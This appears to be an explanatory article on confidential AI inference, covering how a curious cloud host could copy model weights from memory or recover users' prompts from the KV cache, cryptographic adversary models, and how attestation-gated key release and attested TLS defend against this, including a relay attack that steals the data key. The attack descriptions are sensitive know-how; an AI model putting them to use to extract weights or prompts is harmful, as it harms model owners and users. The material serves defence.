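# Honest-but-curious inference endpoints and attestation as a defence against model extraction

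## Who runs a hosted model, and what could the host take?

An inference endpoint is a server that runs a trained AI model and answers requests to it. The host, the organisation that operates the server's machines, is often neither the company that trained the model nor the person who sends the requests, but both parties' secrets pass through its hardware. The company's main secret is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture, the arrangement of the model's layers, can run the model elsewhere. Copying a model against its owner's wishes is called model extraction.

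An honest-but-curious host serves every request correctly but still tries to learn what it can from what it sees, so it can threaten these secrets without customers noticing. Attestation is a defence against such a host. The hardware signs a report that lets a remote party check what software a machine is running before trusting it with anything secret. The value of this defence depends on who the host is and what it could take without attestation.

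### Three parties

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes three parties. The model owner holds the rights to the weights and wants to keep them from everyone else. The data owner sends prompts and files, receives answers, and wants to keep all of these from everyone else. The host wants to sell its service to both, which is easier if it can assure them that it cannot read their secrets. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* adds that the host also distrusts its customers, whose software may carry malicious code or try to break out of its allotted part of the machine. The host therefore has legitimate reasons to watch what runs on its hardware.

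The host and the model owner are often the same organisation, as when a laboratory serves its own model from its own machines. Only the user's data is then exposed. *SpliTEE* (2026), a proposal for private inference, starts from this arrangement. The model is remote, so the user never has access to the weights, and the remaining problem is to hide the prompt from the provider. The weights are at risk from a host only once they leave the owner's machines, which can happen in several ways.

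The most common arrangement is probably a rented cloud. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) describe a setup in which the laboratory controls a virtual machine (a simulated computer that may share physical hardware with others) and everything inside it, while the cloud company owns the servers, the links between processors and the network. They argue that serving a model this way exposes it more than training does. During training, the weights keep changing and stay in a few tightly managed clusters. The finished model is copied to many sites, and each copy sits unchanged in memory for as long as the service runs. Some cloud companies also run the inference service themselves, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google with Vertex AI, so their own software handles the requests too.

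A proprietary model can also run in a customer's data centre, because the customer will not send out its patient records or other files. The customer is then both host and data owner, and the model owner is the party at risk. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, lists this case among the standard uses of attestation, describing a manufacturer that ships a device with a model in it and wants to hide the model's details even from the buyer.

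In January 2024 an unknown user posted the files of a strong language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked copy was watermarked but circulated anyway. Mensch said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the leak is evidence about customers who hold the files, and provides little evidence about hosts who read memory. But it does show that leaking a model takes little skill once another organisation holds the weights.

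Fine-tuning changes the roles again. Suppose a company takes a public model, trains it further on its own records at an inference provider (a firm that runs models for others and charges by use), and saves the result as an adapter, a comparatively small file of extra weights that works on top of the original. The original model is already public, so the only secret weights are those in the adapter. The adapter's owner counts as a model owner in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's scheme, and is usually the data owner too.

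With a router, the data owner may not know who the host is. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a design for distributed inference, has gateways that pass each request to an outside machine. Its possible adversaries include malicious operators of those machines, compromised gateways and curious administrators. *DICOMPUTE* also acknowledges that protecting secret weights can conflict with sending work to untrusted hosts, because a machine needs the model to answer a request. Without further protection, routing to unknown hosts therefore suits models whose weights are already public, where only the prompt is still at risk.

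### What there is to take

| Asset | What it is | Who loses if the host reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | The model owner; the public, if the model has dangerous capabilities |
| Architecture | The number, kind and arrangement of the layers | The model owner, if the design is not already public |
| Adapter | Extra weights from fine-tuning | The company that paid for the fine-tuning; possibly the people in its training data |
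| System prompt | Standing instructions that a developer places before every user's request | The developer of the application |
| User prompts and files | What the data owner sends in | The data owner and anyone whom the files describe |
| Answers | What the model returns | The data owner; also the model owner |
| Cached intermediate results | Numbers that the server keeps so as not to compute them again | The data owner |

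The weights matter most because they hold nearly everything the owner paid for. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (tokens are word fragments, and a thousand make about 750 words). At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for roughly 16 trillion tokens. The figures are old and describe older models, but a thief would still save a great deal if the exact numbers were different.

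The public also has a stake. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that anyone who holds a model's weights can alter or remove its safety behaviour, in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Their guidance concerns models that developers publish on purpose, but the same is true of stolen weights, which the owner had decided not to publish. A stolen copy run elsewhere also escapes the owner's filters and monitoring, because those run on the owner's service.

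Sources disagree about how much the architecture matters. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) presents a system that protects the weights but leaves the structure of the computation visible, on the grounds that this structure is largely standard and often public. An earlier RAND report judged the architecture hard to keep secret, since an engineer can memorise it and a thief might infer it from the weights. But *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), treats methods and designs as assets in their own right. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It also notes that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. The architecture is therefore hardly worth guarding if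 the model was fine-tuned from a public one, but a host that takes the weights of a leading laboratory's own model may also get part of the laboratory's research programme.

The harm to the data owner depends on what the prompts contain. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of health records that an insurer processes with a cloud-hosted model. A thief could misuse the records directly. Even if the thief only trained another model on them, outsiders might extract names, addresses and medical histories by prompting that model. An adapter trained on private records presumably carries the same risk.

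Answers are a less obvious asset, because the model owner sends them out on purpose, but they are valuable to a copyist in bulk. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers to reproduce some of its abilities without seeing its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. An outsider has to send the questions and pay for the answers, whereas a host that can read the traffic gets every customer's questions and answers free, with no unusual account activity to reveal the copying.

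The cached results are keys and values, two lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token of a text. The model needs them again for every later token, so servers store them in the KV cache. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Shadow in the Cache* that services usually encrypt the user's connection but almost always leave this cache in plaintext, because encrypting gigabytes of it would slow the answers too much.

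Luo and colleagues then show how to turn the cache back into text. The attacker needs the weights, which a host has if it owns the model or runs a public one. It runs a candidate for the first token through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting key and value with the stored ones. A close match identifies the token, and the attacker moves on to the next. Recovering one token at a time makes the attack practical. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs at most 100 million trials, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once could take up to 100,000 to the power of 1,000. Trying the likeliest tokens first reduces the number of trials much further. A host that has the weights and keeps the cache can therefore recover users' prompts, even if it keeps a promise not to log them.

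### Why ordinary encryption leaves the weights open

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, divides data into three states: at rest in storage, in transit over a network, and in use by a program. Encrypting data in the first two states is routine. An owner can upload an encrypted model file to a cloud, and users can reach the endpoint over an encrypted connection. Neither measure protects data while it is in use. Running a model mostly means multiplying the user's input, converted to numbers, by the weights, and ordinary processors can multiply numbers only in readable form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat full decryption of weights, inputs and outputs as necessary for inference, and consider methods that compute on encrypted numbers too immature for models of this size.

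Take a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, which is two bytes. The weights occupy

70 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 140 × 10⁹ bytes,

or about 140 GB. When the service starts, the server reads this file from disk, decrypts it if necessary, holds it in ordinary memory, and passes it to the memory of its GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. There the weights stay. On an unprotected server, an administrator with root privileges (unrestricted rights over the operating system) has a choice of places to copy them from. The easiest is probably the disk, together with the decryption key that the serving program has to hold. If the owner has closed that route, memory remains, and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of cloud-hosted language models, names the inspection of raw memory by such administrators as a way to extract both prompts and weights.

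A raw copy of memory has no labels showing where one layer ends and the next begins. According to Jain and colleagues, this hardly protects the owner, because common serving software stores the weights in large unbroken blocks in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out the layers and their shapes.

Copying does not disturb the service either. Inference and copying both only read the weights, so users keep getting the same answers. Heavy copying could slow the machine, but an administrator can spread it out over time. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, TunnelS, that extracted the contents of GPU memory while the link between GPU and processor was idle, without interrupting inference. The size of the weights offers little protection. Transferring 140 GB takes just under two minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. RAND considers the size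 of large models an advantage for the defender because it makes copying easier to notice. This helps against a thief who has to get past the network's monitoring, but a curious host runs that monitoring itself and does not need to send the copy anywhere.

The host of an unprotected endpoint is therefore restrained by contract, reputation and its own internal discipline. *DICOMPUTE* lists access controls, short-lived credentials, sparse logging and audits as useful measures, but says they do not prove confidentiality. Keeping data in a particular country or building does not prove confidentiality either, since administrators there can still read the data. *Confidential computing*, a note from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), links the growing interest in protecting data in use to organisations moving their processing out of their own data centres and losing direct control of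 it. Jain and colleagues say that most inference still runs without such protection. They give no count, but an endpoint should probably be treated as unprotected unless its operator can show otherwise.

### The vocabulary of the defence

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine, whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to provide some assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or change the data in use inside it, or change the code. Its examples of such parties include the host's operating system, its administrators and the infrastructure's owner.

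A *confidential virtual machine* is a whole virtual machine that runs as a trusted execution environment (TEE). The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022) specifies that the hardware must shield everything in it from the host's operating system and from the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones. Intel sells the technology as TDX and AMD sells it as SEV-SNP.

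A *measurement* is a cryptographic hash of the software and settings loaded into a TEE. A hash is a short fingerprint of its input. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and in practice any change to the input gives a different one.

*Remote attestation* is how a distant party checks such a measurement. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, and a verifier compares the report with the expected values. The distant party can then decide whether to trust the machine with a secret.

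A *key management service* stores encryption keys and uses or releases them only for callers that meet a stated policy. A model owner can write the policy so that only a TEE with the right measurement gets the key to the weights. An administrator who copies the encrypted 140 GB file from the disk then cannot read the weights.

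## What does "honest but curious" assume about a host?

The phrase comes from secure computation, the branch of cryptography in which several parties compute a result together while keeping their inputs from one another. An honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, party uses its real input and follows the protocol exactly, but keeps everything it sees for later analysis. The assumption restricts what the party does during the protocol, but the only limit it puts on what the party may work out later is finite computing power.

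### The simulation test

A protocol is safe against such a party if the party learns nothing from it beyond the output the party is meant to receive. "Learns nothing" is hard to define because the party may already have known a good deal. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) sets out the standard solution, which is to compare what the party sees with what someone could have made up without access to the other side's secret.

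Suppose two parties hold inputs x and y, and a protocol is supposed to give them the outputs f₁(x, y) and f₂(x, y). The first party's view is

view₁(x, y) = (x, r; m₁, …, mₜ),

where r stands for its random choices and m₁ to mₜ are the messages it receives. The protocol keeps y private from a semi-honest first party if there is an efficient program S₁, called a simulator, such that for all x and y

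S₁(x, f₁(x, y)) ≈ view₁(x, y).

The sign ≈ means no efficient test can distinguish the two sides with more than a negligible advantage. The simulator is not given y. If the view it produces is indistinguishable from the real one, anything the party could compute from the real view, it could also have computed from its own input and output. A second simulator has to do the same for the other party.

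When the output is random, the simulated view must also be consistent with both parties' outputs. Lindell gives the example of a function that should give each party an independent random sample from their pooled lists. A faulty protocol could give both parties the same sample. Each party's view would look correct on its own, but each party would know what the other had received.

The test does not cover anything that follows from the output itself. If two colleagues securely compute the sum of their salaries, each can subtract their own to find the other's, and the protocol still counts as secure. Hosted models have the same gap. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues, 2020) describes Otak, an inference service that runs across two clouds. The paper excludes attacks that approximate a model from its answers, because secure computation alone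 cannot prevent them. Distillation by a paying customer is therefore a separate problem from a host that reads memory.

### What an ordinary endpoint shows its host

At an endpoint, the model owner supplies the weights W, and the data owner supplies a prompt and should receive the answer. The host supplies no secret and should receive none, so its simulator is given almost no information. Definitions of encryption usually give the simulator the length of the hidden text, since encryption does not conceal it. It seems fair to give the host's simulator the sizes of the model file and the messages for the same reason.

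On an unprotected server, the host's view contains the decrypted weights, the prompt, the answer and the cached keys and values. For the 140 GB model of the previous section, the simulator would have to write out 1.12 trillion bits that it has never seen. The definition has to hold for every possible W, including one that the tester knows, so the tester could easily expose the fake by comparing its weights with W.

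The endpoint fails this test even if the host follows the protocol exactly. A semi-honest party may store everything it sees while running the protocol, so an administrator who copies the weights out of memory is still following it in the cryptographer's sense.

The result depends on the roles. When a laboratory hosts its own model, W is the host's own input, so the simulator is given it. The prompt and the answer are then the only things the simulator cannot generate itself.

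### Malicious and covert parties

Lindell calls the semi-honest party "a very weak adversary model", and shows why with a protocol called oblivious transfer. A sender holds two secret bits. A receiver should learn one bit of its choice and nothing about the other, and the sender should not find out which one it chose. The protocol works as follows:

1. The sender publishes a scrambling function that anyone can run forwards but only the sender can run backwards.
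2. For the bit it wants, the receiver picks a number, scrambles it and sends the result. For the other bit it draws a scrambled value directly, so it does not know which number lies behind it.
3. The sender unscrambles both values and uses a hard-to-guess bit of each result to mask the matching secret.
4. The receiver removes the mask whose number it knows. It cannot remove the other.

This is secure if the receiver is semi-honest. But a receiver that makes one small departure from the instructions, picking and scrambling two numbers of its own, can remove both masks and learn the sender's second bit as well. The sender cannot detect this because it sees two random-looking values either way.

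Some problems become trivial under the semi-honest assumption. Lindell notes that two semi-honest parties who want a fair coin toss can let one of them toss a coin and announce the result. This works only because the assumption rules out lying about the result.

A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. To define security against it, cryptographers imagine a trusted outsider who collects everyone's inputs, computes the function and returns the outputs. A protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve no more in a real run than in this imaginary one. Such protocols exist for any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently, but they can be inefficient. Aumann and Lindell (2010) wrote in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* that very few truly efficient ones were available at the time.

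They proposed an intermediate kind of party, which they call covert, that is willing to cheat but not if it is likely to be caught. They think this describes many companies and institutions, which cannot be assumed honest but have strong reason to avoid the embarrassment of exposure. The deterrence factor ε, a number between 0 and 1, measures a protocol's strength against a covert party. If the party follows a strategy that cheats successfully with probability p, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε × p.

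Without the multiplication by p, the requirement could be impossible to meet. In the earlier conference version of the paper, Aumann and Lindell consider a party that cheats in only one run out of a hundred. It can be caught in at most 1 per cent of runs, so no protocol could reach a flat 50 per cent detection rate.

In their protocol for two parties, detection comes from spot checks. One party prepares ℓ scrambled copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one of them at random to check that they are correct. A single bad copy escapes only if it happens to be the unopened one, which has probability 1/ℓ. The protocol also splits each input bit into m random shares, to block a different way of cheating. Together these give

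ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

With ℓ = m = 3, this is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and with ℓ = m = 10 it is about 0.9. The protection is much more efficient than full security against malicious parties, but it allows some cheating to succeed.

### Would the risk of detection protect the weights?

Suppose a host gains 10 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 100 if the owner finds out. If the chance of detection is q, the host can expect

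10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q.

A host that gains G by cheating undetected and loses L if caught is deterred once the probability of detection, q, exceeds G/(G + L). If the loss is ten times the gain, this threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Cheating less often does not help the host, because it reduces the expected gain and the expected loss in the same proportion. A protocol with a deterrence factor of 1/2, meaning that it detects cheating at least half the time, would be more than enough to deter a host with these payoffs.

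This calculation fits weight copying poorly, mainly because q is so hard to raise. The spot checks work because a cheat has to send something the other party can inspect, but a host that copies W from memory sends no such message. In their conference paper, Aumann and Lindell insist that the protocol itself should detect cheating, because the honest parties may otherwise have no usable test for it. Since the host runs the monitoring at an unprotected endpoint, the owner would probably learn of the theft only if an employee talked or the copy turned up in public, as Mistral's model did.

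Nobody has a good estimate of q for a host that keeps its copy in-house, but it could easily be far below 1/11. If q is one in a thousand, the host in the example expects to gain 9.89 out of a possible 10. Aumann and Lindell similarly argue that a definition covering only attackers who avoid any noticeable risk would give no protection against one who accepts a one-in-a-million risk.

A host also has to succeed only once in copying a finished model's weights, because they stay the same. To read users' prompts, it must keep cheating for as long as it wants new ones. If each day carries an independent 1 per cent risk of detection, the chance of being caught within 100 days is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

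The payoffs may also be much less favourable to the owner than in the example. If the weights are worth 1,000 to the host and the loss on detection is still 100, the threshold rises from 1/11 to 10/11. This assumes that a host caught copying loses what it took. In the stronger version of Aumann and Lindell's definition, a cheat who is caught learns nothing. In the weaker version, the cheat may keep the secret, which they compare to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. An owner can sue over copied weights, but cannot be sure of getting every copy deleted. If the host keeps the benefit of 1,000 and pays a penalty of only 100, copying is still profitable even when detection is certain.

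The covert model may well describe a commercial host's motives better than the semi-honest model does. But the owner of unprotected weights can take little reassurance from it, because deterrence requires a reasonable chance of detection and a penalty that outweighs the value of what the host keeps.

### Why researchers assume it anyway

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* presents Talaria, a system that splits inference between a confidential virtual machine and ordinary GPUs. The paper gives three reasons for treating the cloud as honest but curious: providers have economic and reputational incentives to follow the protocols they deploy, attestation and limits on what software may do already constrain both sides, and earlier work on confidential inference mostly made the same assumption.

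The argument from reputation is the strongest. A cloud company depends on the trust of thousands of customers, and one exposed theft could cost it more than any single model is worth. Contracts add damages to that loss, and a right to audit may raise the chance of discovery. But the paper's wording is that *detected* tampering would destroy customers' trust, so the argument is about a covert host and weakens as detection becomes less likely.

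Attestation is an odd reason to assume that a host is honest. If attestation stops a host from deviating, the protection comes from attestation, and the host's honesty does not matter. Yet the paper explicitly excludes a malicious or compromised provider that bypasses the attested software. Following earlier practice makes systems easier to compare, but it is not evidence of how hosts behave.

Whether the assumption is reasonable also depends on which secret it protects. In Talaria, the cloud provider already holds the model and is curious about the prompts and answers, while the client is curious about the weights. Talaria's reasons for trusting the cloud therefore don't automatically extend to a host that runs someone else's model, because the weights are much more valuable than the prompts and answers, and the host would need to copy them only once.

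A stronger argument for the semi-honest model is that it rules out accidental leakage, as Lindell points out. That can be enough for parties that broadly trust each other but want no record of their inputs left elsewhere. A host that never had the weights in readable form cannot leak them through a backup or a crash report. Proofs are also simpler because a semi-honest party's behaviour is known exactly, and researchers often build a semi-honest protocol first and strengthen it later.

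The first objection is that the word "host" makes an organisation sound like one person. Nawaz and colleagues list three groups that could read a model's parameters at a cloud provider: rogue system administrators, hackers who get into its infrastructure, and government agencies. Concern for the company's reputation restrains each of these groups less than it restrains the company.

An administrator who sells the weights keeps all the money, while the employer suffers most of the reputational damage. In the earlier calculation, L for the administrator is the loss of a job and perhaps prosecution, which may be small compared with the price of a leading model. Intruders have no reputation with the customers to lose, and once they have the host's privileges they can do whatever the host can. If a company is legally compelled to cooperate, its incentives may reverse, because it could be penalised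 for refusing.

Some of these cases still fit the semi-honest model. An administrator who only reads a memory dump, or a court that orders the company to hand over what it has stored, obtains the view of a host that followed the protocol. A protocol that keeps the weights out of that view therefore protects against them too. The model does not cover an intruder who replaces the serving software or an order to install a modified version, because the host's machines then stop following the protocol and a proof of security against semi-honest parties no longer applies.

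Nawaz and colleagues assume that Otak faces an honest-but-curious adversary and that its two clouds do not collude. An honest-but-curious host may follow every instruction and still share what it has seen with another host afterwards, so a design that divides a secret between hosts has to assume separately that they will not do this.

### Why attest an honest host?

Using attestation to check an honest-but-curious host seems pointless. If the protocol tells the host to start a confidential virtual machine with agreed software, a host that follows the protocol will do so.

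Separating isolation from attestation resolves the puzzle. Isolation addresses curiosity by reducing the host's view. If the hardware keeps the trusted execution environment's memory unreadable, the host sees an encrypted model file and encrypted traffic instead of W and the prompts. A simulator can produce that view. Lindell shows how for encryption in general. The simulator encrypts a string of zeros of the right length, and if the encryption is secure, nobody without the key can tell the difference. For the example model, it would encrypt 140 GB of zeros. The host therefore learns nothing about the weights from its view except their size.

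This argument treats the hardware as a black box, as does the formal definition by Nawaz and colleagues, in which the attacker can use the trusted hardware but sees only its inputs and outputs. If the real hardware leaks anything else, the leak becomes part of the host's view and the simulator must reproduce it too.

Attestation deals with a host that lies about having isolation at all. From a distance, an owner cannot tell a confidential virtual machine from an ordinary one whose operator merely calls it confidential. The host could also start a genuine one with altered software that sends the weights out after decrypting them. A signed report on the hardware and the loaded software lets the owner withhold the decryption key in both cases. If the hardware works as intended, the possibilities are these:

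| Set-up | Host that follows the protocol but looks | Host that lies about the set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | Reads the weights | Reads the weights |
| Attestation without isolation | Reads the weights from memory | Reads the weights from memory, even with the agreed software running |
| Isolation without attestation | Sees encrypted data | Reads the weights by using an ordinary machine or altered software |
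| Isolation, attestation and key release | Sees encrypted data | Receives no key, so sees encrypted data |

Attestation adds protection beyond isolation only if the host might deviate from the protocol, which a semi-honest host by definition does not do. A design that relies on attestation therefore assumes a stronger adversary than "honest but curious" suggests, even if its designers use that term.

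AMD's products moved in the same direction. According to enclaive's *Threat Model*, a vendor's summary of AMD's position, the early versions of AMD's memory encryption, SEV and SEV-ES, were designed for a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that might have security holes but was not malicious. Encryption gave substantial protection under that assumption. A hypervisor that tried to read a virtual machine's memory got only encrypted bytes, according to AMD's white paper on the successor, SEV-SNP.

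A hostile hypervisor can do damage without reading a virtual machine's data. It can restore an old copy of an encrypted memory page, so that the virtual machine continues with out-of-date data, or change which page appears at which address. SEV-SNP adds integrity protection against such attacks, which would make little sense if the hypervisor were semi-honest and never tampered with memory. Singh, in *SEV-SNP Overview*, recommends the technology wherever the hosting environment cannot be trusted, but claims only that it protects against a malicious hypervisor "in specific ways".

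In *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, Powell (2022) describes a threat model in which the cloud provider is trusted with neither confidentiality nor integrity. The provider may run malicious hypervisors, attach malicious devices, configure the platform insecurely, or start the virtual machine from an altered image. AMD does trust the provider for availability, so the host can still switch the machine off. A model owner can tolerate this, since a host that refuses to run the model makes no money from it and learns nothing about the weights.

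Talaria shows the same mismatch from the client's side. Its threat model also describes the client as honest but curious, meaning that it follows the protocol while trying to work out the provider's weights. Yet the provider checks a hash of the software in the client's confidential virtual machine to stop the client from modifying it to recover the weights, which a client that followed the protocol would never do.

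## How does attestation keep the host from reading the weights?

A model owner uses attestation to decide when to release the key to the encrypted weights. In the reference design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025, ordinary programs on the host's machine start the trusted execution environment (TEE) and carry its messages. A program inside the TEE decrypts and runs the model. A key management service holds the decryption key and releases it only if it receives an acceptable attestation report.

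### From encrypted file to running model

The owner first encrypts the weights with a random data key, because no later step could protect weights uploaded in readable form. With AES-256, a standard cipher, this key is only 32 bytes long, even for the 140 GB model of the earlier examples. The key service usually encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in the service, so it never has to handle the 140 GB itself. The host stores the encrypted file and learns its size. It can also keep the file for years in case the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this as a separate risk.

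The parties then agree on the software that will run inside the TEE. It is a general-purpose model loader, and it contains no secrets because the host can read its image (the packaged program and operating system) before starting it. The owner inspects the source code and computes the measurement that the hardware should later report, which requires a build process that others can reproduce. Without an agreed measurement, a loader that leaks the weights would pass attestation, since the hardware would issue a genuine report for it too.

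When the host starts the image, the hardware and early boot software measure it as it loads. Birkholz and colleagues describe a chain in which code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each component is measured before it runs because a running component could falsify its own measurement. Once the image is running, the host sees only encrypted memory. An ordinary server in place of the TEE could not produce a report with the manufacturer's signature. The owner also has to refuse TEEs started in debug mode, since the host can inspect those from outside.

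The measurement may cover less than the owner expects. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in a system operated by Confidential AI, where each confidential virtual machine runs many containers (separately packaged programs). The hardware measures the virtual machine at launch, before anyone knows which containers it will run. Two containers on the same machine therefore share a launch measurement, and a key service that checked only that would give either of them the other's key. Confidential AI had to add a separate identity for each workload. A container with a different image or different start-up arguments now gets the encrypted weights but no key.

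When the TEE requests the data key, the key service replies with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The signed report must include the nonce, which shows that the hardware signed the report after the request. The nonce doesn't need to be secret, so the host can safely carry and read it. Without a nonce, the host could submit an old report, and the service would encrypt the data key for an old TEE. Anyone who had since broken into that TEE and taken its private key could then decrypt the data key. Timestamps are an alternative, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no clock and cannot trust an outside one.

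The software in the TEE then generates a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. Anything encrypted with the public key can be decrypted only with the private key. The software passes the public key and the nonce, or a hash of the two, to the hardware, which adds the measurement and signs the resulting report with its attestation key. The host can read the report, but any change to it invalidates the signature. If the report did not cover the public key, the host could forward a genuine report with its own public key, and the service would encrypt the data key in a form the host could decrypt.

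The key service, or a verifier acting for it, has several things to check:

- **The certificates:** They must lead from the signature back to the chip's manufacturer. Otherwise the host could sign a report with a key it had made up.
- **Revocation:** The manufacturer must not have withdrawn any of those certificates. Anyone who extracts an attestation key can sign false reports with it until verifiers stop accepting it.
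- **Freshness:** The nonce must be the one that the service has just sent.
- **The owner's policy:** The measurement must be on the approved list, the firmware recent enough and debugging off. A valid signature alone would let in genuine hardware running the host's own program.

If the service runs outside the host's control, all the host learns from this stage is whether an answer comes back.

If the report passes, the service encrypts the data key to the public key in the report and sends the ciphertext back. The host's programs carry all the TEE's traffic, so they see this ciphertext and could copy the key if the service sent it in readable form.

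The software in the TEE uses its private key to decrypt the data key, then uses the data key to decrypt the weights. The data key and the decrypted weights must stay in protected memory, because the host could read the weights from even one unencrypted temporary file on its disk. If the model runs on GPUs, they must be protected too, and they supply their own attestation evidence.

### A small example

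Suppose the entire software image is a file containing the five letters "hello". Its SHA-256 hash begins 2cf24dba. If the host changes the first byte so that the file reads "Hello", the hash begins 185f8db3. The key service has just sent the nonce 7e19, and the owner's policy is:

release the key if the signature is valid AND measurement = 2cf24dba AND nonce = 7e19 AND debug = off.

Debugging is off in every case below.

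| What the host tries | Measurement in the report | Nonce | Signature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the approved image | 2cf24dba | 7e19 | Valid | Key, encrypted to the TEE |
| Changes one byte of the image | 185f8db3 | 7e19 | Valid | No key |
| Changes the image, then corrects the hash in the report | 2cf24dba | 7e19 | Invalid | No key |
| Sends yesterday's report | 2cf24dba | 03c5 | Valid | No key |
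| Puts its own public key into a genuine report | 2cf24dba | 7e19 | Invalid | No key |

The comparison fails no matter what the changed byte does, so a host that fixes a spelling mistake or installs an urgent security patch gets no key until the owner adds the new hash to the policy.

Eight hexadecimal characters would be too short for real use because they hold only 32 bits. A host would need about 4.3 billion attempts on average to find a malicious image with the same short hash, which an ordinary computer can manage. The full SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, which makes such a search infeasible.

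In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) ran a comparable test on real hardware. They started the approved image three times, and each time the verifier accepted it and the model's owner released the key. They then tried a modified program that still gave its old name and, in a separate test, changed the machine's boot settings. The verifier rejected both, the model's owner did not release the key, and no user input was sent. Two altered starts are a small sample, but the verifier compares hashes, so a larger sample would probably give the same results.

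### Why the report has to belong to the connection

The key service usually reaches the TEE through TLS, the protocol that also encrypts web traffic. A TLS connection keeps outsiders from reading what passes between its two ends. A valid report shows that an approved TEE exists. Neither shows that this TEE is at the other end of this connection, and a host that controls the network can exploit the gap:

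1. The host places an ordinary server of its own in front of the TEE. The key service opens a TLS connection to that server and sends a nonce.
2. The server opens a second connection to the genuine TEE and forwards the nonce.
3. The TEE returns a genuine, fresh report, which the server passes back.
4. Every check succeeds, so the key service sends the data key down the first connection, and the host's server reads it.
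5. The server passes the key on to the TEE, and the endpoint starts as if nothing had happened.

In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this an endpoint-substitution relay. They describe it as an attack on users' prompts, but it works equally well on a data key sent the same way. The attack produces no errors because the genuine service still does all the expected work.

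To prevent this attack, the signed report includes the public key of the TLS connection, or its hash. The key service compares that key with the one at the other end of its own connection and sends nothing if they differ, as they would here. Binding a report to a connection in this way is called attested TLS. The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic also encrypts the data key to the public key in the report, so a server in the middle can forward the ciphertext but cannot decrypt it.

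Designers disagree about what to bind to the report. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls a design weak if it puts only a nonce into the report, and robust if it includes something specific to the session, such as the server's certificate. An attacker would then need the certificate's private key, and *TEE Anchor* assumes that stealing it requires a physical attack on the TEE.

Gu and colleagues are less confident, because a company may reuse a certificate's private key for many connections, and someone might steal it from outside the TEE. An attacker with that key can set up an ordinary server, present a current attestation report for the key and read what clients send. The better choice therefore depends on whether the key has ever existed outside the TEE. If the TEE generated it and never released it, binding the certificate is probably enough. If the company keeps a copy elsewhere, an attacker who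 steals that copy can bypass the hardware's protection.

TLSLatch binds the attestation report to the temporary value that the server contributes to each new TLS connection, and holds back the client's data until the check is complete. This prevents an ordinary server with a stolen certificate key from passing as the TEE. TLSLatch was also faster than the alternatives its designers tried. Requests of 1 KB took 57 to 66 per cent less time than with TNG, an existing gateway, when TNG wrapped the connection in a second layer of encryption.

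Attested TLS can also fail if it drops the server's ordinary identity. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed two protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed standard called TLS-a, that send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client can then check what kind of environment it has reached but not whose server it is, so an attacker can divert the client to a different server. A model owner could therefore release the key to approved software on a machine run by an operator it never agreed to.

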